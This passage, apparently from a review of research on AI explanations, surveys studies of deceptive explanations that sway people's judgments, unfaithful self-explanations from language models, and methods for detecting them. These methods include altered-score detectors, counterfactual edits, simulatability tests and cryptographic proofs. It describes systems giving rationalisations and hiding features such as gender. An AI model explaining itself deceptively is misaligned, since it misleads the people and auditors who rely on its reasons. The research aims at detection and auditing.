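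*Deceptive AI Systems That Give Explanations Are Just as Convincing* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2022) reports the group's earlier, smaller experiment, which had mixed results. The experiment measured how accurately 128 people judged 14 headlines.

| Headlines | Before any explanation | After an honest one | After a deceptive one |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | 53.1% | 83.9% | 41.7% |
| False | 62.7% | 79.3% | 25.8% |

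In this experiment, honest explanations moved people further on true headlines, and deceptive ones moved them further on false headlines. Both experiments suggest that an explanation can strongly move people in either direction, but they don't establish that deceptive explanations are generally more persuasive than honest ones.

Danry and colleagues also examined whether the logic of an explanation mattered. An explanation is logically valid if its truth would guarantee that the verdict is right. For example, an AI might defend the false headline that vaccine production is the leading cause of the climate crisis by saying that vaccine production emits greenhouse gases. This argument is invalid because an industry can emit greenhouse gases without being the leading cause of the crisis. Belief in false headlines was 0.35 points lower after invalid deceptive explanations than after valid ones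 (p = .02). The researchers take this as a sign that training in logic could protect people.

This finding is less secure than the effects of the verdicts. Invalid explanations also went with lower belief in true headlines, by 0.31 points, although that result was not significant (p = .13). A deceptive explanation of a true headline argues that the headline is false, so invalid explanations may have made people doubt whatever headline they were reading, without helping them see the flaw. The study also used only 28 headlines, with one deceptive explanation each. Each combination of true or false headline and valid or invalid explanation must have contained about seven of them, so a few unusual headlines could have affected the result.

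Participants who did well on puzzles with a tempting wrong answer, which test reflective thinking, were not significantly harder to deceive. Those who called themselves knowledgeable about a topic believed false headlines slightly more after a deceptive explanation. This seems to contradict the exam study, in which people who relied on their own knowledge were the best at telling right answers from wrong ones. But participants in the headline study rated their knowledge after seeing the AI's verdict, and a fluent explanation may have made them feel well informed.

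### Arguments about common sense

People might be expected to hold their ground on everyday matters, where they need no expert. Palta and colleagues tested this with GPT-4o's arguments for and against answers to commonsense questions, such as where to listen to the radio in private. People rated how plausible each answer was, from 1 (impossible) to 5 (very likely). These are the mean ratings for the 50 questions taken from CommonsenseQA:

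| Arguments shown | Right answer | Wrong answer | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.35 | 2.41 | 1.94 |
| For the answer | 3.91 | 2.86 | 1.05 |
| Against the answer | 3.28 | 1.96 | 1.32 |
| Both | 3.70 | 2.24 | 1.46 |

People rated wrong answers as more plausible when they came with an argument in favour, but rated right answers as less plausible. Palta and colleagues suggest that when somebody argues that an obvious fact is plausible, listeners infer that it is only plausible. Differences between raters could also explain part of the drop, because the ratings without arguments came from an earlier study.

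Whatever the cause, supporting arguments nearly halved the gap in ratings between right and wrong answers. On a separate set of 50 questions about social situations, the gap fell from 1.76 to 1.03, although the overall shift in ratings was not quite significant (p = .069).

Showing both arguments brought the gap back up to 1.46 on the CommonsenseQA questions, but on the social questions it was 0.97, slightly smaller than with the supporting argument alone. In both sets, people separated right answers from wrong ones best when they saw no arguments at all. Even a balanced pair of arguments may distract people when they can already answer the question.

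The researchers put the same questions to 17 language models. Supporting arguments raised the models' ratings of wrong answers by 0.8 to 1.0 points on average, about twice as much as they raised people's. They raised the models' ratings of right answers by only 0.3 to 0.4 points, so the models also became worse at telling right answers from wrong ones. OpenAI's models reacted most strongly to the opposing arguments, perhaps because an OpenAI model had written them, but the ratings from other developers' models shifted in the same directions. Replacing a human judge with a language model would therefore not remove the problem.

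### People who had already chosen

In one experiment, people hardly changed their guesses after seeing an AI's predictions. Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2023), in *My, my, how can I resist you?*, gave 80 people ten old Eurovision Song Contest entries, each of which had finished first or last. Participants read the lyrics, heard 20 seconds of each song and guessed where it had finished. They then saw predictions from a supposed AI, which the researchers had rigged to be right half the time and to contradict about half of each person's guesses.

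Forty of the participants saw an explanation with each prediction. ChatGPT had written two explanations for every song, one for "winner" and one for "loser", each built around a randomly chosen line of the lyrics. The researchers call these "bogus explanations" because they had no connection to how the prediction was made.

Ten of the 40 people without explanations changed at least one guess to match the AI, compared with seven of the 40 with explanations. The median score on a trust questionnaire, which ran from −2 to 2, was −0.55 without explanations and −0.22 with them. The explanations appeared to reduce compliance while raising stated trust, but neither difference was statistically significant and only 31 people completed the questionnaire. On average, both groups followed the AI in just 8% of the cases where it contradicted them. The experiment is better evidence that people stuck to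 their first choice than that the explanations discouraged them from following the AI. It also suggests that ratings like those in the exam study may not predict what people do.

Participants in the headline study had also committed to an answer first, but they did change their ratings. They could move a slider by a fraction of a point, whereas changing a guess about a song meant reversing it. They also had little information to weigh against the AI's claims about the news, while the song-contest participants had heard the music and knew that the AI had only the artist, country and lyrics.

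Even so, nobody remarked that some explanations praised the singer's delivery, which the AI could not have heard. One person did notice that the explanations were plausible individually but contradicted each other.

### Showing the case for the opposite verdict

A system that can argue for either verdict can also show both arguments. Reingold, Shen and Talati (2023), in *Dissenting Explanations*, tried this with reviews of Chicago hotels, some by real guests and some by people paid to invent a stay. They trained two models to tell the real reviews from the fake ones and chose 20 reviews on which the models disagreed. The main model was wrong about 8 of them, and the second model was wrong about the other 12.

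The 178 participants were split into four groups of about 45, and all of them saw the main model's predictions. The first group saw nothing else. The second also saw highlighted words that supported each prediction. The third saw those highlights and then the second model's opposite prediction, with its own supporting words. The fourth saw the main model's evidence on both sides, but only its final prediction.

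The researchers measured overreliance as the share of the 8 wrong predictions that a participant agreed with. It was significantly lower when participants also saw an opposing model's case than when they saw a single explanation (p < 0.001) or one model's evidence for both sides (p = 0.009). Accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups. Participants who saw the opposing model's case also reported the least trust in the AI, so their stated trust was consistent with their behaviour in this study.

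To measure agreement over all 20 reviews, the researchers used Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

People who saw a single explanation had a kappa of 0.34 with the model. A separate group of 45 people judged the reviews without any AI, and their kappa with the model was 0.115. If chance agreement is 50%, these values correspond to agreement on about 67% and 56% of the reviews. People who saw both cases agreed with the model about as often as people who had no AI.

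The opposing case therefore seems to have cancelled the model's influence without making people better at the task. Accuracy was 61% without any AI and did not change significantly in any group. A participant who rejected one more of the 8 wrong predictions without becoming more accurate must also have rejected one more of the 12 right ones. There was little to gain anyway, because the main model was right about only 60% of these reviews, no better than the people it was advising.

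### Why two arguments can tell a reader more than one

A small calculation, with invented numbers, shows why the second argument can help. Suppose that each verdict on a review is equally likely to be right, and that a system produces a convincing argument for the right verdict 90% of the time and for the wrong one 60% of the time. A reader who sees one convincing argument should put the odds that its verdict is right at

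0.9 / 0.6 = 1.5,

or a 60% chance. Now suppose the reader sees the arguments for both verdicts and only one is convincing. If success on one side is independent of success on the other, the odds in favour of that verdict are

(0.9 × 0.4) / (0.6 × 0.1) = 6,

or an 86% chance. This happens for 42% of reviews. For the rest, both arguments convince or both fail, and the reader learns that the arguments don't settle the matter. Somebody who sees only one side never gets that warning. Their single argument looks just as good whether the argument for the other verdict would have been hopeless or equally strong.

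Comparing a system's arguments for two opposing verdicts can identify the right one only if it is easier to defend. If the arguments are equally convincing, comparing them can still stop a reader from trusting either too much. Readers may also compare the wrong things. A few participants in the hotel study said they had followed whichever model highlighted more words.

The second argument may not have made the difference in that study. The group that saw both arguments also learned that another model disagreed, and no group saw two conflicting verdicts without highlights, so the disagreement alone might have made people cautious. That would also explain why showing one model's evidence for both sides worked less well, since those readers still saw only one verdict.

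*Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2023) reports a similar trade-off for factual claims. When ChatGPT's one-sided explanation was wrong, people judged the claim more accurately if they saw explanations for both "true" and "false". When the one-sided explanation was right, seeing both made them somewhat less accurate. ChatGPT sometimes reached the same conclusion in both explanations, although it had been prompted to argue for opposite ones, and participants used this as a clue. Overall, people who saw both explanations were not significantly more accurate than people who read retrieved passages instead.

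A real opposing verdict is often unavailable, because good models mostly agree. The two hotel models disagreed about only 10% of the reviews in the test data. Reingold and colleagues therefore found ways to produce a dissenting model on demand. In one, they gave the review the opposite label, added it to a set of 320 training reviews, and trained a new model. This produced the opposite verdict for 91% of reviews, and the new models were still about 84% accurate overall. The method can supply an opposing argument for almost any review, but the researchers chose the verdict in advance. Readers can weigh the argument against the first model's, but they should not count it as an independent second opinion.

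## Testing whether an explanation is a rationalisation

Seeing the case for the opposite verdict can make readers more cautious, but they can't tell from it whether either argument describes how the system reached its decision. Finding out requires testing the system. How much a test can reveal depends on what information the tester has, and published decisions and explanations are sometimes not enough.

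### What outsiders can and cannot detect

Schneider and colleagues prove this by imagining a deceiver who reverses every decision. Suppose a company's classifier labels the Garfield review positive because of words such as "enjoyable". The company then swaps the two class names in everything it publishes, so it reports the review as "negative" and cites "enjoyable" as the evidence.

A second company trains the same classifier on data with every label swapped, and publishes the results honestly. This classifier learns that "enjoyable" is a sign of a "negative" review. Both companies publish the same label and the same highlighted words for every review. A detector given only this output has to treat both companies alike, so it either misses the deception or wrongly flags the honest company.

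The proof assumes a detector that doesn't know what the labels mean. Anyone who reads English would find "enjoyable" odd evidence for a negative verdict. Schneider and colleagues compare the deception to always calling cats dogs and dogs cats, which only works on people who don't know what a cat is. A patient who receives a diagnosis of "type 1" or "type 2" may well not know what those labels mean.

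The company also has to exchange the explanations with the labels, which the deceiver in the IMDb experiment did not do. That deceiver reported "negative" for a positive review and highlighted "miscast". If somebody did this to every review, the reviews labelled "negative" would mostly contain praise, but their highlighted words would be complaints, which would be more common in the reviews labelled "positive". A detector could find this mismatch by counting words, without understanding them.

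A second theorem concerns omission, in which a company sets the scores of certain words to zero. Suppose a bank's explanations always give gender a score of zero, and an auditor finds two applications that are identical except that one says "man" and the other "woman". If the bank approves only one of them, gender must have influenced the decision, and the explanations have left it out.

Two real applications rarely differ in only one feature, and nobody can check every possible pair. An auditor who can submit invented applications has a much better chance of detecting a rationalisation. Alice could have caught Bob, the lender who hid the role of her gender, by applying again as a man. But if the decision stays the same, gender may still affect decisions about applicants closer to the borderline, or the model may infer it from something else on the form.

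### Detectors for altered labels and scores

A detector can learn something about the subject from examples. Schneider and colleagues trained neural networks on film reviews with their reported labels and highlighted scores, each marked as honest or deceptive. When the alterations were slight, the detectors were rarely more than 60% accurate, compared with 50% for guessing. When the alterations were strong enough, accuracy exceeded 90% for every kind of deception. Even when the researchers marked 32% of the examples wrongly, the detectors often did better than guessing.

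Reversed labels were easy to detect, probably because a detector could learn to classify the reviews and ignore the highlights. The researchers used only reviews that the original classifier had got right, so a reported label was deceptive exactly when it didn't fit the review. If the classifier had got a review wrong and the company had reported its label honestly, such a detector would have wrongly accused the company of deception.

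Examples of known deception are hard to come by, so Schneider and colleagues also devised a check that doesn't need them. The auditor collects a system's published decisions and trains 35 new classifiers to reproduce them, varying their design and the amount of training data. The auditor then explains the new classifiers' decisions with a trusted method and averages the results, which gives a typical score *m* for each word in each review. The deviation of any classifier M is

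s(M) = average over all words and reviews of (score from M − m)².

The 35 new classifiers show how much explanations differ between models when nobody is cheating. If the published explanations deviate much more than that, somebody has probably altered them.

Whether this works depends on the size of the alteration. If the company adds noise of strength *k* to a word whose true score is *a*, the expected squared deviation is

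(a − m)² + a²k²/3.

If *a* is 1.4 and *m* is 1.2, the honest part of the deviation is 0.04. Noise with *k* = 0.1 adds less than 0.01, which is too small to distinguish from the ordinary differences between models. Noise with *k* = 0.8 adds about 0.42. In the experiment on film reviews, the check detected noise reliably only when *k* was at least 0.8. At *k* = 0.8, a published score can be anything from a fifth of the true score to almost twice it.

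Omissions are easier to detect. A hidden word has a published score of zero, so if its typical score is m, its squared deviation is m². Hiding one word with a typical score of 2 therefore adds more to the total (4) than hiding two words with typical scores of 1 (1 + 1 = 2). Schneider and colleagues report that the check reliably detected even small omissions.

The check can't expose the company that swapped the class names, because the new classifiers would learn the swapped names too. The auditor also has to guess roughly what kind of model the company uses. Schneider and colleagues recommend laws that give auditors access to the model itself. The auditor could then run a trusted explanation method on it and compare the results.

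### Taking away the word that mattered

A language model explains itself in prose, so there are no scores to compare. But a stated reason often implies how the model would behave in a slightly different case. Suppose the model calls the Garfield review negative and says the word "miscast" decided its verdict. If that is true, removing the word should change the verdict.

The tester replaces "miscast" with a marker such as "[REDACTED]". Deleting it would leave an ungrammatical sentence, and writing "well cast" would add praise that was not in the review. The tester then submits the altered review in a new session, because in the old one the model could read its earlier verdict and might try to be consistent with it. Since the model's answers vary, the tester repeats each question 20 times. These results are invented:

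| Review submitted | "Negative" verdicts out of 20 |
|---|---|
| Unchanged | 17 |
| "miscast" hidden | 6 |
| "swimming" hidden | 17 |

The last row is a control. Hiding an unimportant word made no difference, so the drop from 17 to 6 is due to the loss of "miscast", and the explanation passes the test. If the second number had been 16, the word could not have been decisive, though it might still have contributed. The reviewer also wrote that Claude Rains seemed "out of place", a similar complaint that might have kept the verdict negative with "miscast" hidden. Hiding both remarks would test that.

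A rationalisation can also pass this test. Anyone defending the label "negative" will probably pick the harshest word in the review, and that word is likely to influence most classifiers. The test confirms what the explanation implies about the model's behaviour, regardless of how the explainer came up with it.

*Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?* (Madsen, Chandar and Reddy, 2024) presents a general method for checking a model's explanations against its behaviour. Five open models were asked for three kinds of explanation: a list of the words the model needed for its verdict, a copy of the text with those words blacked out, and an edited text that would reverse the verdict. The model then classified the altered text in a new session, where it could also answer "unknown". If the explanation was faithful, the model should answer "unknown" when the important words are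 removed and reverse its verdict on the edited text. On IMDb reviews, the most faithful explanations were edited texts for Llama 2, lists for Mistral and blacked-out texts for Falcon 40B.

They concluded that people should not trust self-explanations in general. They also warned that a failed check is less informative than a passed one, since a different prompt might have produced a faithful explanation. *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models* (2025) applies the same check to newer models.

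### Models that rewrite a review to reverse their own verdict

Later studies have focused on edited texts, which researchers call self-generated counterfactuals. *Can LLMs Explain Themselves Counterfactually?* (Dehghanighobadi, Fischer and Zafar, 2025) tested whether seven open models could rewrite one-sentence film reviews so that the model's own verdict would change. In a new session, the verdict changed as intended for between 42% and 99% of the rewritten reviews, depending on the model.

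These researchers also ran the test without starting a new session. With the earlier conversation still in view, the success rate of a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 fell from 92% to 54%. Success rates rose on maths problems, which the models had to rewrite so that the answer would be a particular number. Mistral Small's rate, for example, went from 0% to 86%. Testing in the same session can therefore make an explanation look much worse or much better than it is.

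A high success rate doesn't guarantee a useful explanation. Gemma 2 27B reversed its verdict on the film reviews 99% of the time, but its edits amounted to 72% of the text. Replacing most of a negative sentence with praise will change nearly any classifier's verdict, so it does little to identify which words mattered.

Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, used data simple enough to measure how much of each edit was unnecessary. In one task, the models judged whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year, given their age and education. The researchers asked each model about all 1,920 combinations, so they knew the smallest change that would reverse each verdict. When the seven models were asked for such a change, their suggestions worked 97.14% of the time on average but were usually much larger than necessary. In a similar task about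 house prices, OpenAI's o3 often turned a cheaper house into the largest in the data, with five bedrooms, four bathrooms and 10,000 square feet.

When the researchers asked for the *smallest* change, the average success rate on the income task fell to 36.30%. The models mostly suggested changes too small to have any effect. When the researchers reworded the income question in 50 ways for Llama 3.3 70B, 91.4% of its unsuccessful changes failed every time, so random variation doesn't explain these failures.

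*An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models do better when they first name the words behind their verdict and then edit only those. It covered ten models and two tasks, which were classifying film reviews and judging whether one sentence follows from another. It measured how often the edit reversed the model's verdict, and what share of the edits fell on passages that people had marked as evidence. The table shows the results on film reviews for four of the larger models.

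| Model | Verdict reversed, edit only | Verdict reversed, words named first | Edits on marked evidence, edit only | Edits on marked evidence, words named first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 79.9% | 93.5% | 35.9% | 46.2% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 82.4% | 89.4% | 43.9% | 58.4% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 92.0% | 82.4% | 42.5% | 60.2% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 94.0% | 82.9% | 54.3% | 59.8% |

Naming the words first made all four models' edits look more sensible to a human reader. For the two Qwen models, it also made the edits less likely to reverse the verdict, so the explanations looked better but were less faithful. Kalyvas and colleagues present this as the general effect of the prompt, but their results are mixed. Across both tasks, the edits reversed the verdict less often in 9 of 20 cases, including all six for the three largest Qwen models, and more often in the other 11.

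Dehghanighobadi and colleagues found a more consistent drop with a similar prompt. On the one-sentence reviews, the success rate fell for six of their seven models. The edits also usually became smaller, which made them less likely to reverse a verdict even when they changed the right words. Smaller edits can't fully explain the drop, because Llama 3.3 70B made larger edits with this prompt (66% of the text instead of 42%) and its success rate still fell from 94% to 83%.

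Model size made more difference than the prompt. Kalyvas and colleagues found that the success rate rose by about 12 percentage points with each doubling in model size. The smallest Llama model reversed its verdict on only 3% of film reviews when asked only for an edit.

### Predicting other decisions

An explanation can also be tested by how well it helps an observer predict the model's decisions on inputs it doesn't mention, a property called simulatability. An explanation can pass this test even if the rule it describes is a bad one. *Self-CTRL* (2026), which uses simulatability to train models, gives the example of a model that refuses a request if and only if it contains the word "bomb". An accurate statement of this rule would let an auditor predict every refusal, including the mistaken ones.

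Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, measured simulatability with a second model as the observer. The first model might decide whether a patient has heart disease and explain its answer. The observer sees the patient's details and the answer, and predicts what the first model will decide about a similar patient. It does this once without the explanation and once with it. If A₀ is its accuracy without explanations and A₁ its accuracy with them, the normalised gain is

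(A₁ − A₀) / (1 − A₀).

Suppose the observer makes 1,000 predictions and gets 800 right without explanations and 860 right with them. The gain is 0.06 / 0.20 = 0.30, so the explanations have reduced the number of errors by 30%. This is a net figure, and the explanations might have corrected 90 wrong predictions while making 30 correct ones wrong.

The researchers tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. Five models, some of them among the 18, served as observers. The researchers used 7,000 pairs of cases, most of them from real records on subjects such as diabetes, staff turnover and income. The two cases in a pair usually differed in one or two features. Every model's explanations reduced the observers' errors, by between 11.0% and 36.5%. By subject, the gain ranged from 6.0% for moral dilemmas to 42.8% for diabetes.

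Some explanations were badly misleading. In about 6% to 15% of cases, depending on the model, all five observers predicted wrongly after reading the explanation. In one such case, GPT-5.2 had to choose whether a car should continue straight and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It chose to continue, citing the principle of not intervening when the numbers are equal. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve.

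### When a rationalisation predicts well

An explanation can predict behaviour without describing the process that produces it. Mayne and colleagues replaced each self-explanation with one from a model of a different family that had given the same answer. The second model was explaining its own decision and had no information about how the first reached its answer, so its explanation was a rationalisation as an account of the first model's decision. The gains below are averages for the top three models in each family.

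| Model family | Gain from its own explanations | Gain from other models' explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% |

The substitutes kept between 88% and 95% of the gain. A real observer hasn't drawn every possible conclusion from the input and the decision, and an explanation that mentions the patient's chest pain helps it draw some of them. The calculation for the loan letter, by which a rationalisation adds nothing to what the input and the decision already reveal, assumed a reader who had drawn them all. Models trained on similar text also tend to weigh evidence similarly, so one model's reasons can be a fair guide to another's decisions.

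Self-explanations still had a statistically significant advantage in every model family, ranging from 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points. Mayne and colleagues take this as evidence that models have some privileged knowledge of themselves. Most of the models could also have drawn on their private reasoning, but the Gemma models had none and still showed an advantage. However, a model may not need to observe its own decisions to have this advantage. If it generally gives a lot of weight to age, that tendency could influence both its verdict and which factors it mentions afterwards.

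*Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026) also found that explanations can be useful even when they are written after the decision. Models answered yes-or-no general knowledge questions, and their explanations helped both people and other models predict their answers to altered versions. For the weaker of two model judges, explanations written after the answer raised accuracy by 31.5 percentage points on average, and chains of thought by 30.2. For the stronger judge, the figures were 15.6 and 14.9. These gains may be a little inflated, because the judges could apparently decline to guess, and an explanation may have made them more willing to answer. The gains also varied with how the researchers altered the questions.

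Unexpected behaviour is harder to explain in a way that helps an observer. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) searched tens of thousands of prompts, mostly from real conversations, for surprising behaviour. In one case, Google's Gemma 3 27B misread a line of code whose two parameters were named "max" and "min". It made the mistake in 26 of 30 attempts, but in only 1 of 30 when the parameters were named "a" and "b". An AI agent ran 5 to 15 such experiments on each behaviour, and the results served as test questions for an observer.

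Three tools that describe a model's internal activations did not help the observer answer these questions, although all three had helped in earlier tests on models with implanted quirks. One tool's output usually mentioned both the feature and the behaviour, but it stated that one caused the other in only 0.6% of the cases where this was true. Karvonen and colleagues also trained models on the results of such experiments. This made the models much better at predicting whether a given edit would change their own behaviour, but training them to explain that behaviour had weaker, mixed results. Behaviour of this kind should also be a hard test for a rationalisation, because reasons that fit most models' decisions are little help in predicting that the names of two parameters will cause an error.

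### The dispute over altering the input

Researchers disagree about whether tests that alter the input suit language models. Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Plausible to Actionable* that they don't. A language model can give different answers to the same question, and removing a comma can change its answer, so a changed answer doesn't necessarily mean that the altered word mattered. A model can also rely on what it learned in training and still call a review negative after every negative word has been removed. A text with words blacked out is also unnatural, and the model may respond to that instead of to the missing words.

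Repeated queries and controls account for much of the randomness in models' answers. Karvonen and colleagues collected 30 responses to each prompt and counted an edit as effective only if it changed the frequency of the behaviour by at least 50 percentage points. Mayne and colleagues estimated how far randomness limited the gain for two of their models. An observer who always predicted Qwen3-32B's most likely answer would have achieved a gain of 77.8%, while the gain from its explanations was 35.6%, so randomness accounted for less than half of the shortfall from 100%.

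If a model names three words as the basis for its verdict and gives the same verdict without them, it did not need those words. If it relied on knowledge from training instead, that counts against its explanation. Herrewijnen and colleagues acknowledge that an unchanged verdict can be evidence that the explanation is unfaithful.

Sensitivity to wording can serve as a test. Szeider (2026), in *LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance*, gave four leading models a task without telling them it was impossible, and had them rate their discomfort from 1 to 7 at every step. They could use a tool that was described as returning them to a neutral state but did nothing for the task. After they used it, their ratings fell by 1.17 points on average. A tool with a neutral description had less effect. The ratings were therefore a poor guide to progress on the task, though Szeider acknowledges that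 they might have tracked some internal state that the description had changed.

Mayne and colleagues agree that many of the older tests are inadequate, but for different reasons. Tests that look for unmentioned hints or errors in reasoning find less and less as models improve, and random changes to a text often produce nonsense. Mayne and colleagues used real records instead, which are at least plausible. But to distinguish the bank that decided by debt from the one that decided by postcode, a tester needs, for example, an applicant who is in debt but lives in another street. If the records contain no such person, the tester has to invent one.

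Madsen and colleagues note that some researchers think passing these tests shows only that a model is consistent with itself. Wang proposes a stricter standard for accounts of human choices, which is to run the same test on a program that writes reasons for a known outcome and see whether it does equally well. The comparison with other models' explanations was a test of this kind, and self-explanations passed it by a small margin.

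Herrewijnen and colleagues would rather judge self-explanations by whether they help people act, for example by giving a doctor arguments for and against a diagnosis. But they also say that nobody can safely act on an unfaithful explanation, so their proposal still requires a way to measure faithfulness.

### Proving which model produced an explanation

All of these tests depend on the tested model being the one that makes the decisions. A bank could show auditors one model and use another for its customers. *ExpProof* (Yadav, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) uses cryptography to prevent this without making the bank reveal its model.

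The bank first publishes a commitment, a short string computed from the numbers that make up its model. The string reveals nothing about those numbers, and the bank cannot later find a different model that matches it. Each customer then receives a decision, an explanation and a zero-knowledge proof. The customer can use the proof to check that the bank computed the explanation correctly from the committed model, without learning anything else about the model.

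The explanations come from LIME, which fits a simple model to the area around one applicant. It invents many similar applicants, gets the bank's model to decide about each, and gives the closer ones more weight. An invented applicant at distance *d* has the weight

exp(−d² / σ²),

where σ determines how quickly the weight falls off. LIME then looks for a weighted sum of the features that matches the decisions as well as possible, and reports the features with the largest weights.

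LIME invents applicants at random, so a dishonest bank could run it repeatedly and publish the explanation it liked best. In ExpProof, the bank commits to a secret random number in advance and the customer supplies another. The sum of the two determines the invented applicants, so neither side can choose them. The settings, such as σ, are also fixed in advance. Under these rules, Bob could no longer choose his criterion after seeing the possible explanations.

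With small neural networks, producing a proof took at most 1.5 minutes and checking it took 0.12 seconds. A customer needs only their own decision and explanation, whereas a consistency check would also need many other people's, which Yadav and colleagues consider unrealistic for an individual to obtain.

The proof establishes where an explanation came from, but not that it is a good one. A bank could commit to a model built to look fair on the artificial applicants LIME generates while it discriminates against real ones. A version of the method for language models, if somebody developed one, could prove that a particular model wrote a self-explanation, but the explanation could still be a rationalisation.

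### What each test needs and misses

| Test | What the tester needs | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Detector trained on examples | Examples marked as honest or deceptive | Slight alterations, and kinds of deception not among the examples |
| Pairs that differ in one feature | A way to submit invented inputs | A hidden feature that acts through a stand-in, such as a postcode |
| Comparison with retrained models | Many published decisions and explanations, and a good guess at the type of model | Class names exchanged throughout, and mild noise |
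| Removing the stated reason | Repeated queries in new sessions | A rationalisation that names an influential word |
| Predicting other decisions | Many related inputs and an observer | A rationaliser that weighs evidence as the model does |
| Swapping the model's answer | Control over the transcript | Rationalisations of answers that nobody has swapped |
| Probes and circuit tracing | The model's activations | Computation that the method does not capture |
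| Cryptographic proof | The company's cooperation | A poor explanation method, or a model built to fool it |

When a clerk overrides a model's loan decision by hand, the model does not change, so even full access to its internals would not reveal the override. An auditor could detect it by running the same application through the model again. A customer could detect it by demanding a proof that covers both the decision and the explanation, which the bank could not produce.
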